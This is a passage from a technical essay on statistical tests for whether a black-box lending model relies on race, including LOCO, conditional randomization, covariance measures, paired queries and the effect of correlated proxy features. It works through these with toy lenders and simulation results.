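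Such false alarms don't require hidden digits. Suppose race has nothing to do with the score. The learner will usually still give race a little weight by chance, which may leave g slightly more accurate than h or slightly less. Once training is over, the median excess error m is a fixed number. If m is above zero, the LOCO null is false, and a large enough test set will reveal it. If m is below zero, a large test set will almost never lead to a rejection. Leaving aside the case where m is exactly zero, this means that

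P(reject) → P(m > 0) as the number of test applicants grows,

where the probability on the right is over the luck of training. Nothing keeps it below 5%.

Suppose race is a coin flip, independent of everything else, and the auditor, as a precaution, gives h a column of random coin flips in place of race. Then g and h come from the same learner, trained on X plus a meaningless column. Swapping the two columns would swap the predictors and reverse the sign of m, so by symmetry m is positive half the time (ignoring ties), and the false-alarm rate of this nominal 5% test approaches 50%.

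The problem is less visible with a small test set. Suppose that g happens to be better for 51% of the population in half of all training runs and for 49% in the other half. The sign test would then reject about 8% of the time with 1,000 test applicants, 32% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000. Collecting more test data makes LOCO a better test of its own null, but also makes it more likely to wrongly reject the conditional null.

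How often this happens depends on the learner. If the lasso drops race, every Δ is zero and the sign test never rejects. In linear regression with few fields, an irrelevant column usually makes predictions slightly worse, so lucky training runs are uncommon. If something systematically makes h predict worse, as a software default probably did in the random-forest examples, the rate could approach 100%.

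Other tests have the same weakness. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* studies a kernel test, which predicts both variables from X and then checks the residuals for dependence. If the prediction errors stay fixed while the test set grows, the test will almost surely reject a true null. In two simulated scenarios, the false-alarm rates were 21% and 10%. In another simulation with 200 test records, false alarms rose sharply for some kernel settings when the predictors were trained on 200 records, but stayed under control with 1,000. Sample splitting doesn't fix this, because the errors are already in the predictors when testing begins.

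### Knowing how race depends on the other features

The coin-flip example suggests a repair. A random column was a fair stand-in for race there because race was itself a coin flip. In real data race is associated with income and address, so a fair stand-in has to have the same association. If the auditor knows e(x), the probability that A = 1 for an applicant with features x, the conditional randomization test gives exact p-values:

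1. Compute any measure of how much race matters, such as the size of the weight the lasso gives it.
2. Draw a fake race for every applicant, using the probabilities e(x), and compute the same measure with the fake column.
3. Repeat step 2, say, 99 times.
4. The p-value is one plus the number of fake measures at least as large as the real one, divided by 100.

Under the conditional null, the real column is another draw from the same distribution as the fake columns, so its measure is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. Chance variation in training no longer matters, because it is as likely to favor any fake column as the real one.

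The original version refits the model for every fake column. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe two versions that need less computation. The holdout randomization test fits a single model and, on separate test data, compares its errors when given the real column with its errors when given fake ones. The distilled version predicts the outcome from X once, then tests whether the attribute explains any of what that prediction missed.

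The holdout version is closely related to LOCO. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, note that redrawing a feature given the others and refitting without it have the same population target. With squared errors, though, redrawing gives twice the value. For the direct lender's auditor, leaving race out adds 15² = 225 to the squared error per applicant. A redrawn race is wrong half the time and adds 30² = 900 when it is, for an average of 450.

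All of this requires knowing e(x). Reyero Lobo and colleagues list settings where it is reasonable to treat the distribution of the features as known, such as clinical trials, where researchers control the features, and problems with abundant unlabelled data. Nobody assigns race at random in real applications, but an auditor with a large archive of unscored applications could estimate e(x) well, and one who invents applications and assigns race at random knows it exactly.

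Lee and colleagues propose weighting one group's files so that their features resemble the other group's, then comparing the scores directly. The weights are a ratio of two densities, which by Bayes' rule contains the same information as e(x), so their method relies on much the same assumption.

Knockoffs extend the idea to many features at once. The analyst makes a synthetic copy of each feature, and the copies must imitate the joint distribution of all the features, which is harder than imitating one. Each feature then gets a score W that is positive if the original looks more important than its copy. For an irrelevant feature, the sign of W is a fair coin flip, so the number of large negative scores shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The analyst flags every feature with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

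(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the false-discovery rate at or below q, but it is poorly suited to auditing a single attribute. The numerator is at least 1, so with q = 10% the procedure flags either no features or at least ten.

### Assuming smoothness

Shah and Peters offer a test of their own, the generalised covariance measure. The auditor predicts S from X and A from X, and multiplies the two leftovers for each applicant:

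R = (S − predicted S) × (A − predicted A).

The test statistic is √n times the average of R, divided by the standard deviation of R. Under the conditional null and some conditions on the predictions, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. The test therefore rejects the null at the 5% level when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The main condition is that the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Neither prediction has to be very good, because the bias depends on the product of their errors. It is enough for each mean squared error to shrink faster than 1/√n, and predictors of a single reasonably smooth feature do better than that.

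The condition is harder to meet when there are many features. If X has d continuous features and no simpler structure, at least one of the two relationships must have smoothness d/2. For ten features, that means roughly five well-behaved derivatives. An auditor is unlikely to have reason to believe this of a lender's formula, which may well contain cut-offs. Simpler structure, such as a linear relationship involving only a few features, would relax the requirement.

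The measure can also miss reliance on a feature because it averages over applicants. Suppose a lender deducts 30 points from applicants with A = 1 if their incomes are below average and adds 30 points if they are not. If half the applicants are in each income group, and each group is evenly split by race, R is −7.5 for one group and +7.5 for the other. The average is zero, so the test has no power. LOCO would detect this lender easily, because leaving out race adds 15 points of error for every applicant. Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, describe another failure, for symmetric effects of a numerical feature. A lender that penalised the youngest and oldest applicants equally could pass a covariance test for age.

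### Comparing similar applicants

An auditor can also group applicants into coarse cells, such as an income bracket within a district, and shuffle race inside each cell. This gives an exact test of independence given the cell, rather than given all other features. Suppose that within the bracket from 30,000 to 40,000, applicants with A = 1 earn 34,000 on average and the others earn 36,000. A lender that ignores race and gives 2 points per thousand of income will score the groups 4 points apart on average, and an auditor with a large enough sample would flag it.

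Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, bound the damage. They let the auditor form cells after seeing X, for example by pairing each applicant with a near neighbour. For pairs, the false-alarm rate under the original conditional null is at most the level plus

4 × the sum over pairs of (mismatch in A) × (mismatch in S).

For a binary attribute, the mismatch in A is the difference between the two applicants' values of e(x). The mismatch in S is the largest difference, across all ranges, in the probability that their scores fall in a range. As with the covariance measure, the two errors multiply, so a close match on either A or S reduces their product.

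At the size of a typical audit, the bound guarantees a small excess only if the pairs are very closely matched. With 1,000 applicants in 500 pairs, guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point requires the product to average no more than 0.000005, for example a mismatch of about 0.2 percentage points in both A and S. The real excess may be much smaller than the bound. Chen, Hore and Barber also show that neighbours become better matched as the sample grows, whatever the population, but that this can happen arbitrarily slowly, which is why their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. They also find that using pairs instead of larger cells causes at most a constant loss of power when the relationships are smooth.

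The theory behind both methods fits deterministic lenders poorly. If a lender ignores race and the auditor has recorded every input, X determines the score. Two neighbours whose scores differ by even one point then have the largest possible mismatch in S, which is 1. The theorem for the covariance measure doesn't apply in this case, because it requires some randomness in the score once X is known. Both methods then depend entirely on how well the auditor can model race. Adding a little random noise to each score would help, since it can't create dependence on race where there was none, though it would reduce power somewhat.

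Assumptions can also concern the shape of a relationship. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a monotone relationship, for instance that the chance of belonging to a group only falls as income rises.

### Semi-knockoffs

Reyero Lobo and colleagues designed semi-knockoffs to work with any trained model and to avoid splitting the data. For each applicant, the auditor would create two imitations of the attribute by predicting it once from X alone and once from X and the score, then adding to each prediction a random error taken from another record. For a binary attribute, the auditor would use logistic regression to predict probabilities. The auditor would then put each imitation into the model in place of the real attribute, compute the two losses, and apply a sign or Wilcoxon test to the differences.

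If the conditional null is true, the score adds nothing to the prediction, so the two imitations have the same distribution and each is equally likely to give the larger loss. If the null is false, the imitation that uses the score should be closer to the truth and give smaller losses.

The p-values are exact if the analyst knows both prediction rules. In practice the analyst has to estimate the rules, which weakens the guarantee. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under the null and some regularity conditions, the two distributions of losses approach each other at a rate of 1/√n. This doesn't establish that the p-values are valid, because a sign test on n records can detect an imbalance of about that size. They conjecture that the signs of the differences also behave as the test requires, and support this with simulations.

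The main semi-knockoff experiments used 300 records and 50 features, repeated 50 times. In a linear setting, versions of LOCO with corrections for the vanishing variance found little, and the one that refits on separate data sometimes exceeded the target false-alarm rate. The holdout randomization test lost power because it splits the data. In a harder setting, where an irrelevant feature was a noisy copy of the only relevant one, semi-knockoffs averaged over five random draws had the most power. On a breast cancer dataset, they flagged features as relevant with three kinds of model while controlling the error rate, as measured on one artificial irrelevant feature. These results make semi-knockoffs a promising option for small audits, but none of the experiments involved a binary protected attribute or the outputs of a deployed model.

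### LOCO compared with the covariance measure

Zheng and Raskutti compare the two methods by how variable each estimate is relative to its average size when the feature does matter. In a linear model the covariance measure is always more efficient. For two normal features with variance s² and correlation ρ, and noise with variance σ², the ratio of efficiencies is

(4σ²/β² + 2(1 − ρ²)s²) / (σ²/β² + 2(1 − ρ²)s²),

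where β is the coefficient of the feature under test. The ratio lies between 1 and 4. It is close to 4 when the effect is weak compared with the noise, so LOCO would need up to four times as many records for the same relative precision. It is 1 when there is no noise, which is the situation of an auditor who has recorded every input of a deterministic lender.

For non-linear effects, the covariance measure outperforms LOCO only if the effect is sufficiently correlated with the feature. In simulations with 1,000 records and 20 features, eight of them relevant, it found more of the relevant features than LOCO in an additive model, but not the ones with a quadratic or cosine effect. When the outcome depended on interactions, both methods missed most of the relevant features. In another simulation, LOCO made more false discoveries than the covariance measure when an irrelevant feature was correlated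 with a relevant one.

Testing all p features requires fitting 2p models for the covariance measure and p + 1 for LOCO, but testing a single protected attribute requires two models with either method. An auditor testing the conditional null for race would therefore do better to start with the covariance measure, and use LOCO to look for effects that change direction between groups of applicants.

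### Why proxies disappear

No test of the conditional null can detect discrimination by the postcode lender, or by any other lender that discriminates only through features the auditor holds fixed, because the null is true for these lenders.

Proxies also make direct use of race harder to detect. The tests rely on applicants whose race differs from what their other features would suggest, and there are few of these when the proxies are good. For the direct lender, the squared-error version of LOCO is 900 × e(x)(1 − e(x)), averaged over applicants. This value falls as the proxies improve, even though the lender's formula, with its 30-point deduction, stays the same. It is 225 if the other features carry no information about race, 144 if they identify race correctly for 80% of applicants in each group, 43 at 95%, 9 at 99%, and zero at 100%, which is the case of the duplicate lender.

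The auditor can detect the postcode lender by conditioning on income alone. Among applicants with the same income, its scores average 18 points lower for A = 1, so the test would reject with enough data. Such a rejection shows that race and score are associated among people with equal incomes, but it no longer shows that the formula uses race. The association is evidence of wrongdoing only if postcode is not a legitimate reason for the difference. The auditor therefore has to make a legal and moral judgment about which features are legitimate before choosing what to hold fixed.

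## Applying the test to a model that can only be queried

LOCO compares a predictor trained with race to one trained without it, and the lender's auditor cannot produce the second because f is fixed. Leaving the race field blank is not equivalent, because the model still applies the weights it learned when race was available and must handle the missing value, for example by filling in an average or applying a separate rule for people who decline to answer. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) points out that many auditing methods require either retraining the model or probing its interface, and that the owners of proprietary models often allow neither freely. The auditor can refit only surrogates, and must first decide what they should predict.

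### Scores or repayments

If the surrogates predict the lender's score S, LOCO tests whether race helps to predict what the lender does. If they predict repayment instead, it tests whether race helps to predict who repays, which can give a different answer. Suppose a factory that mostly employed people with A = 1 closes, and its former workers repay less often than others with the same income, debts and postcode. Race then helps to predict repayment, and the auditor would flag a lender whose formula ignores race. If instead race carries no information about repayment but the lender deducts 30 points for A = 1, a test on repayments would flag the lender only by chance.

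A test on repayments also leaves out refused applicants, who are the most likely to have a complaint.

Outcomes are more useful for the follow-up question of whether the data support a difference in scores. Tan and colleagues tried a method for this on four public datasets. They train two transparent models of the same type on the same records, a mimic model that imitates the scores and an outcome model that predicts the real outcomes, then compare how much each feature contributes to the two models. If the mimic model deducts 30 points for A = 1 and the outcome model finds no extra risk, the lender should explain the deduction. A difference in both models does not necessarily clear the lender, because the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination. A test of whether f relies on race has to use S as the response variable.

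### Why the lender's own model cannot replace g

Once S is the response, there is a tempting shortcut. The auditor can already get the score of any applicant from f, so why train g at all? With f as the full predictor, the excess error becomes

Δ = |S − h(X)| − |S − f(A, X)| = |S − h(X)|,

because f reproduces its own scores perfectly. This can never be negative. Suppose an innocent lender uses a slightly curved formula for income, and the auditor's h misses every score by a tenth of a point. With 1,000 test applicants, all 1,000 differences are positive and the sign test gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The auditor would get the same p-value for sex, for shoe size and for a column of random numbers. The calculation measures only how well h imitates f.

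To fix this by ignoring misses below some threshold, the auditor would still have to train g, because the right threshold is the error that the same learner makes when it has race. The purpose of g is to make the same sort of mistakes as h.

The shortcut still fails if the auditor switches to repayments. The lender may have trained f on a million loans, while the auditor has 1,000 for training h. In that case, f would probably predict repayment better than h even if f ignored race, and the auditor would mistake the effect of more training data for reliance on race.

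The problem disappears if f appears on both sides of the comparison, as it does in the model reliance of Fisher and colleagues. Their main version is a ratio, which can't be used here because it divides by f's error on its own scores, and that error is zero. Their subtraction version does work. If the auditor gives each applicant the race of another applicant chosen at random, the direct lender's average squared error rises by 450, as it did when the auditor redrew race. For a lender that ignores race, the result is exactly zero, whatever its formula. Unlike LOCO, this method requires live queries with altered applications.

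### A protocol with two surrogates

The following version keeps the guarantees of Lei and colleagues.

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the protected attribute A, the list X of other features, the learner and its settings, the measure of error, and the level of the test.
2. Draw 2,000 applicants at random from the population that the audit is about, with A recorded for each.
3. Submit each application unaltered and record the score S.
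4. Split the applicants at random into a training half and a test half.
5. On the training half, train g to predict S from A and X. With the same learner and settings, train h to predict S from X and a column of random values in place of A.
6. On the test half, compute Δ for each applicant and apply the sign test, dropping the zeros if the lender returns only approvals and refusals.

The proofs don't depend on where the response comes from, so the response can be the output of a formula instead of a natural outcome.

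Step 3 never alters an application, so a log of past scores would work just as well. Live queries still help because the auditor could score another 50,000 archived applications and add them to the training half. Each score takes only one query, whereas a repayment takes years to observe.

These extra applications should come from real people. If the auditor invents them and assigns race by coin flip, h is trained on data in which race is unrelated to postcode, so it can't learn to use postcode as a proxy for race. It would then do worse on the real test applicants than a predictor without race could, and Δ would be too large.

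Training each surrogate several times and averaging the predictions also helps. According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), a fitted model's error enters LOCO as its excess risk, which under squared error is its mean squared distance from the best possible predictor, and averaging models directly reduces that distance. The auditor should average the predictions before computing any errors, because averaging ten separate LOCO values leaves each of them with the error of a single model.

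### From the surrogates to the lender

When this protocol rejects the null hypothesis, the auditor can say, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, that this particular g predicts the lender's scores better than this particular h for more than half of the population. (With zeros dropped, the claim is that g is better more often than it is worse.) Concluding that f uses race takes two further steps that the p-value does not cover.

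The auditor first has to argue that h did worse because it lacked race, not because it happened to fit badly. As with the random forests, a difference between the estimation errors of h and g can look like importance. If f is deterministic and X contains all its other inputs, the mean squared error of g is (1 − R²) times the variance of the scores, where R² is the share of that variance that g reproduces.

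Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, give an idea of how large R² can be. They trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical variables, and audited 32 versions through queries alone. Surrogates written by GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 128 terms, reached a mean R² of 0.976 on later patients. A simpler regression with 42 terms reached 0.959. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, and the regression reached only 0.904 for one of them. Access to the internal weights of the two unaltered networks raised the mean R² only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951.

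Even with R² values this high, the surrogates' remaining error is large compared with a typical effect of race. Suppose the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 50 points (a variance of 2,500). At an R² of 0.976, g has a mean squared error of 60. Race would contribute as much if the lender deducted about 15 points and the other features were independent of race. At 0.904 the error is 240, which corresponds to a deduction of 31 points. Much of this error cancels, because g and h are usually wrong about the same applicants. But the auditor can't assume that it all cancels, and a large test set can detect a difference of a few units between two errors of 240.

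An auditor should therefore report the R² of both surrogates next to the p-value, and treat a small Δ between two poor surrogates as no evidence about f. With live queries, the auditor can also check g directly by flipping race in an application and seeing whether f's score changes as much as g's prediction, though an auditor who can do this has little need for g.

The second step is to argue that X contains every other input that f uses. An auditor who fills in the application form knows what is on it, but the lender may add other data, such as a credit-bureau file or the applicant's type of phone. If f is deterministic, two applications with identical records and different scores prove that X lacks an input. Such pairs are rare, so Tan and colleagues propose a statistical check. If the lender uses a missing feature that also helps to predict repayment, the errors of the mimic model should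 be positively correlated with those of the outcome model.

If the test does not reject, the auditor learns even less. The lender may ignore race, g may have failed to learn a real effect from 1,000 applications, or the other features may identify race so well that h could predict well without it.

### What LOCO estimates with perfect surrogates

The last possibility is not a failure of the surrogates, as the population target of LOCO under squared error shows. Assume that f is deterministic and that X contains all its inputs apart from A. The best predictor with race is f itself, which has no error. The best predictor without race is the average score of all applicants with the same X. Its mean squared error is the variance of the scores around those averages, so the LOCO value is

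ψ = E[Var(f(A, X) | X)].

Here f can safely replace g, because h is also ideal and would exactly match an innocent lender's model. *Feature Importance* gives the same formula, which is known as the upper Sobol' index.

Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, list several equivalent forms, one of which makes the binary case easy. Take an applicant's features X, draw two values of A independently from its distribution given X, and compare the two outputs of f. Then ψ is half the average squared difference. If A is binary and p(x) stands for the probability that A = 1 given x (the e(x) of the conditional randomization test), the two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When they differ, the squared difference is the square of the gap between f's two answers. Hence

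ψ = E[p(X)(1 − p(X)) × (f(1, X) − f(0, X))²].

This generalizes the earlier expression that showed how good proxies hide the direct lender's use of race. For a lender that deducts 10 points, ψ = 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 if p is 0.5 for everyone. If p is 0.99 for half the applicants and 0.01 for the other half, ψ = 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, although f is the same.

The LOCO value is therefore a poor basis for comparing lenders that serve different populations. A lender that deducts 50 points in a segregated city, where p is 0.99 or 0.01, has a ψ of 24.75, about the same as one that deducts 10 points in a mixed city. The auditor can also lower ψ by adding a field to X that reveals race, even if the lender changes nothing.

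The pattern is similar with absolute errors. The best predictor without race predicts the likelier group's score, so its error for everyone else is the full gap. The mean excess error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) times the gap. For a 10-point gap, this is 5 points at p = 0.5 and 0.1 points at p = 0.99.

*Feature Importance* recommends a normalised LOCO, which for a binary attribute divides ψ by the average of p(1 − p). If the gap is the same for every applicant, this recovers the squared gap, 100 in both examples. If the gap varies, the result is a weighted average of the squared gaps that mostly reflects applicants whose race is hard to guess from their other features. The correction helps with moderately good proxies, but with a perfect proxy it is zero divided by zero, and with a nearly perfect one the auditor divides one small, noisy estimate by another.

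An auditor needs more than one index. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) reports the same conditional variance alongside the variance that the protected attribute explains on its own, both divided by the total variance of the outputs. It calls an influence "bouncing" if it reaches the output only through another input. Its example is a college where gender affects which department people apply to, and some departments are harder to enter. The next table gives both variances for the three toy lenders, without dividing by the total variance, and adds the average squared change in the score when the auditor flips only race.

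| Lender | Variance explained by race alone | LOCO value ψ | Squared change when race flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 225 | 225 | 900 |
| Postcode | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate | 225 | 0 | 900 |

No two lenders have the same row, so an auditor who knew all three numbers could tell them apart.

Bénesse and colleagues state that if the conditional variance is zero, the protected attribute has no direct causal link to the output. The duplicate lender is a counterexample, because its formula uses race even though its ψ is zero. The inference is valid only if race varies among applicants who match on everything else.

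### Changing only race

The last column of the table needs no surrogates. If race is one of f's inputs, an auditor who can submit altered applications can obtain both f(0, x) and f(1, x). Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built a tool called Themis on this idea. They call software causally fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic alone never changes the output, which is the same condition as the input null.

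For a deterministic f, one mismatched pair refutes the input null without any statistics. The auditor needs no learner or random sample, and doesn't have to know the correct score, because the pair's two scores only have to match. Cen and Alur emphasise that auditors can attribute query results to the deployed system itself. A LOCO rejection, by contrast, is about two models trained to imitate that system.

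Paired queries also detect reliance that doesn't show up in group averages. Galhotra and colleagues describe a bank that lends to a random 30% of one race and to the 30% of the other race with the most savings. Both groups get loans at the same rate, but the bank uses different criteria for each.

Because one pair is enough, the auditor can search for it. Searching helps most when the lender returns only decisions. Suppose the direct lender approves scores of 600 or more. Applicants with A = 0 then need an income of 50,000 and those with A = 1 need 65,000, so flipping race changes the decision only for applicants who earn at least 50,000 but less than 65,000. A few randomly chosen pairs could easily miss that range. But the auditor can take one application, set A = 0, and find the lowest income that gets approval by halving the range with each query. Starting from a range of 128,000, seven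 queries locate it to the nearest thousand. Seven more with A = 1 show that the lender requires an extra 15,000 of income from that group. Cen and Alur recommend this general strategy of choosing each query based on earlier answers, because it gives an audit more power.

An auditor who wants to know how many applicants are affected by race has to sample. Themis draws random applications, calculates the share q whose output changes with race, and stops when the margin of error z√(q(1 − q)/r) is small enough, where r is the number of applications drawn so far. If race changes the decision for 13% of 1,000 applications, the margin at 95% confidence is about 2 percentage points. The formula is unreliable when no decision changes, because it gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation shows that if race changes none of 1,000 decisions, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%.

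By default, Themis draws its inputs uniformly from all valid forms, so its 13% would be a share of possible applications, not of people. An auditor of the lender would do better to draw real applicants and flip their race, which the tool also allows. With an estimate of p(x), two queries per applicant then give ψ as the average of p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the two outputs. So if race is on the form and the auditor can alter it, there seems to be little reason to estimate ψ with surrogates, which add their own errors.

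### When paired queries are not an option

Many lenders don't ask for race, so their models have no race input to flip, and the input null is true. If X also contains every input that f uses, the conditional null is true as well, and only imperfect surrogates could cause a LOCO rejection.

LOCO becomes informative about such a lender when X leaves out some of f's inputs. The auditor may not know about them, or may omit them on purpose, as when testing the postcode lender on income alone. The gap in the formula for ψ is then the difference between the two groups' average scores among applicants with the same X, and the postcode lender's ψ rises from zero to 81. This is probably the best use of LOCO in an audit, although it detects unequal scores rather than the use of race in the formula.

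The auditor may also have only a log. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses an extreme version of this problem, explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone. It concludes that, without access to the model, explanations can be true to the data but not to the model. The two-surrogate protocol has the same limitation. It can show that race helps predict the logged scores, but two lenders with identical logs will get identical results even if only one of them uses race.

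In other cases the auditor can submit the altered application, but no real applicant matches it. This happens with the duplicate lender, whose customer code, C, equals the race indicator, A, for every real applicant. The lender could deduct 30A, 15A + 15C, or 30C points, and every real applicant would get the same score under all three formulas. Flipping race alone would move the score by 30, 15 and 0 points, respectively. A learning algorithm might produce any of the three formulas more or less by chance.

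The paired query gives the correct result for each formula, but the differences between the formulas affect no one. If the auditor flips the code along with race, the score changes by 30 points every time, which is probably closer to what a regulator wants to know. But the auditor must then decide which other fields should change with race, which is easy for a duplicate code and much harder for income or postcode. If the auditor flips race alone, some lenders' software may also reject the mismatched race and code or send the application to a human, so the auditor would be measuring the error checks.

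Finally, f may be random, as it can be when a language model scores the applications. The same form submitted twice may get two different answers, so one pair with different answers doesn't show that f depends on A, and the auditor has to repeat the queries. If the lender approves a certain application 60% of the time with A = 0 and 50% of the time with A = 1, the auditor needs about 390 submissions of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

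Another option is to submit one pair for each of 1,000 applicants, drop the pairs in which both applications get the same decision, and apply the sign test to the rest. This spreads the queries over the population, but a penalty for some applicants can cancel a bonus for others. The order of submission should be random, so that a change to the lender's model halfway through doesn't coincide with a switch from one race to the other.

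LOCO works on random outputs without repeated queries, because the randomness adds equally to the expected squared errors of g and h. However, the randomness reduces the test's power and limits what it can find. *Disentangled Feature Importance* explains that LOCO with squared error can detect only differences in average outputs, which is a weaker standard than conditional independence. Suppose that among otherwise identical applicants, those with A = 0 always score 600, while those with A = 1 score 570 or 630 with equal probability. The averages are equal, so ψ is zero. With a cut-off of 590, the lender approves everyone in the first group and half of the second. An auditor would find this difference by training the surrogates to predict the decision instead of the score.

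## Simulation studies of correlated features and unstable training

Good proxies lower the LOCO value of race even when the lender's formula stays the same. The same thing happens with a numerical attribute, and a linear example shows how fast. Suppose a lender's score is S = βA + θZ, where A is age and Z is the length of the credit history, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with correlation ρ. A surrogate without age can estimate it from Z, and the best linear estimate is ρZ. Refitting therefore raises the weight on Z from θ to θ + βρ and leaves an error of β(A − ρZ). Under squared error, the LOCO value is the variance of that error:

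ψ = β²(1 − ρ²).

With β = 1, this value falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.75 at ρ = 0.5, 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.99, even though the weight on age is the same in all four cases.

With more features, 1 − ρ² becomes u, the share of the variance of A that the other features together cannot predict, so ψ = β²u. Several weak proxies can lower u more than one does. For example, u is 0.75 if one feature has a correlation of 0.5 with age, but 0.55 if nine features have that correlation with age and with each other. An auditor who looked only at pairs of features would underestimate how much the proxies reduce ψ, so it seems sensible to report u alongside any LOCO value.

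*Feature Importance* calls this effect "correlation distortion".

### Refitting and permuting

The shrinkage comes from refitting, which lets the new model shift weight onto the remaining features. Permuting a feature prevents this because it shuffles the feature's values among applicants while keeping the model fixed. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) derive formulas for the square root of the increase in squared error under both methods in linear regression. For a feature with a variance of 1, permuting gives β√2 regardless of the correlations, and refitting gives β√u.

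That is a rewritten form of their refitting formula. The original uses a different measure of collinearity and relies on a conjecture about how the other features take on the removed feature's weight. Squaring their result gives β² times the unpredictable part of the feature's variance, which matches the exact formula above, so the conjecture seems safe. Their version of LOCO shuffles the feature in the training data instead of deleting it, which is similar to giving h a column of random values as a precaution.

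The formulas were checked on simulated data with 3 to 12 features, 20 to 2,000 records and ten levels of collinearity, with 100 runs for each combination. For three features with a coefficient of 1, raising the correlation between each pair from 0 to 0.99 lowers a feature's importance from 1 to 0.15 when it is measured by refitting the model without the feature. Importance measured by permuting the feature rises from 1.41 to 2.26, but only because the features' variance grows with their correlation in this design. Linear regressions matched the theory closely, except that refitting overstated importance in small samples by a factor of about √(n/(n − p)) for n records and p features. This factor is 1.58 for 20 records and 12 features but 1.01 for 1,000 records and 20 features, so an auditor with a typical sample can ignore it.

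Random forests followed the same trends, but less closely. Their LOCO values were generally too low when collinearity was weak and too high when it was strong. All the data came from a linear relationship, so the study does not cover lenders whose decision rules use cut-offs or interactions.

An auditor who shuffles age in applications submitted to f learns how f responds to age, while shuffling it in a surrogate's inputs shows only how the surrogate happened to divide the weight between age and credit history. Bladen and colleagues explain that forests tend to overstate the importance of correlated features with effects in the same direction, because a tree splits on one feature at a time and the shared effect makes each feature a good candidate for early splits.

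### Removing the correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, keep LOCO's comparison but apply it to an imaginary population. Decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would take if the attribute were independent of all the other features, with the formula and the distributions of the attribute and of the other features unchanged. In the linear example it equals β² for every ρ. For a binary attribute it is

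ψ₀ = π(1 − π) × E[(f(1, X) − f(0, X))²],

where π is the overall share of applicants with A = 1. The ordinary LOCO value ψ has the same form, but uses each applicant's own probability p(X) in place of π. For the direct lender, ψ₀ is 225 however well the other features predict race.

An auditor who can query the model live can compute ψ₀ from two queries per applicant, but one who has only a log must estimate f for combinations that rarely occur, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history, where any learner will be unreliable. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this extrapolation error.

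The simulations tested several estimators on four artificial populations, with 10,000 records and 100 runs for each. The general estimator assumes no particular form for the relationship. The restricted one assumes that the relationship is linear in the tested features or a few of their powers, and that these features interact with the others only through simple products. The table shows how many of the 100 confidence intervals contained the true decorrelated value, with two learners at their default settings.

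| True effect of the tested features | General, additive model | General, forest | Restricted, additive model | Restricted, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, with a close proxy | 79 | 75 | 97 | 30 |
| Product of two features, each with a proxy | 88 | 0 | 92 | 91 |
| Cubic, no proxy | 20 | 21 | 98 | 85 |
| Quadratic, plus an interaction with a proxy | 83 | 5 | 85 | 100 |

Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that no method does well in every setting and that the general estimator rarely works. An auditor would have far fewer than 10,000 records and would not know which restrictions suit the lender's formula. The third row also shows that ordinary LOCO can fail. Without a proxy, LOCO and decorrelated LOCO have the same true value, and LOCO intervals contained it in 98 of 100 runs with the additive model but in none with forests.

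In a later simulation with 1,000 records, *Feature Importance* made one feature roughly three times the square of another, which left large regions without data. The decorrelated LOCO estimates were far too low.

Perfect correlation makes the decorrelated value impossible to estimate from a log. The duplicate lender's log fits deductions of 30A, 15A + 15C and 30C points equally well, where C is the customer code. The decorrelated value for race is 225 under the first formula, 56.25 under the second and 0 under the third. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", and more data would not help. According to *Feature Importance*, any confidence interval would have infinite length, which seems right because the log cannot distinguish the three formulas. The problem disappears if the auditor can query the model live.

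Strong but imperfect correlation is nearly as bad. In a linear model, the number of records needed to estimate β with a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). This means about five times as many records at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0, and about 50 times as many at ρ = 0.99.

### Sharing importance among correlated features

*Disentangled Feature Importance* uses a different correction. The analyst transforms the correlated features into independent ones, measures the importance of each, and then distributes that importance among the original features according to how strongly each original feature varies with the independent ones.

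One of its simulations has ten normally distributed features. The outcome is five times the first feature plus noise. The second feature has no effect on the outcome but has correlation ρ with the first. The next table gives the true values for these two features under the definitions.

| Measure | Used feature, ρ = 0.2 | Used feature, ρ = 0.8 | Unused feature, ρ = 0.2 | Unused feature, ρ = 0.8 |
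|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 24 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 24.5 | 17 | 0.5 | 8 |

The Shapley value averages the accuracy gained by adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. In this example, it gives the same numbers as disentangled importance.

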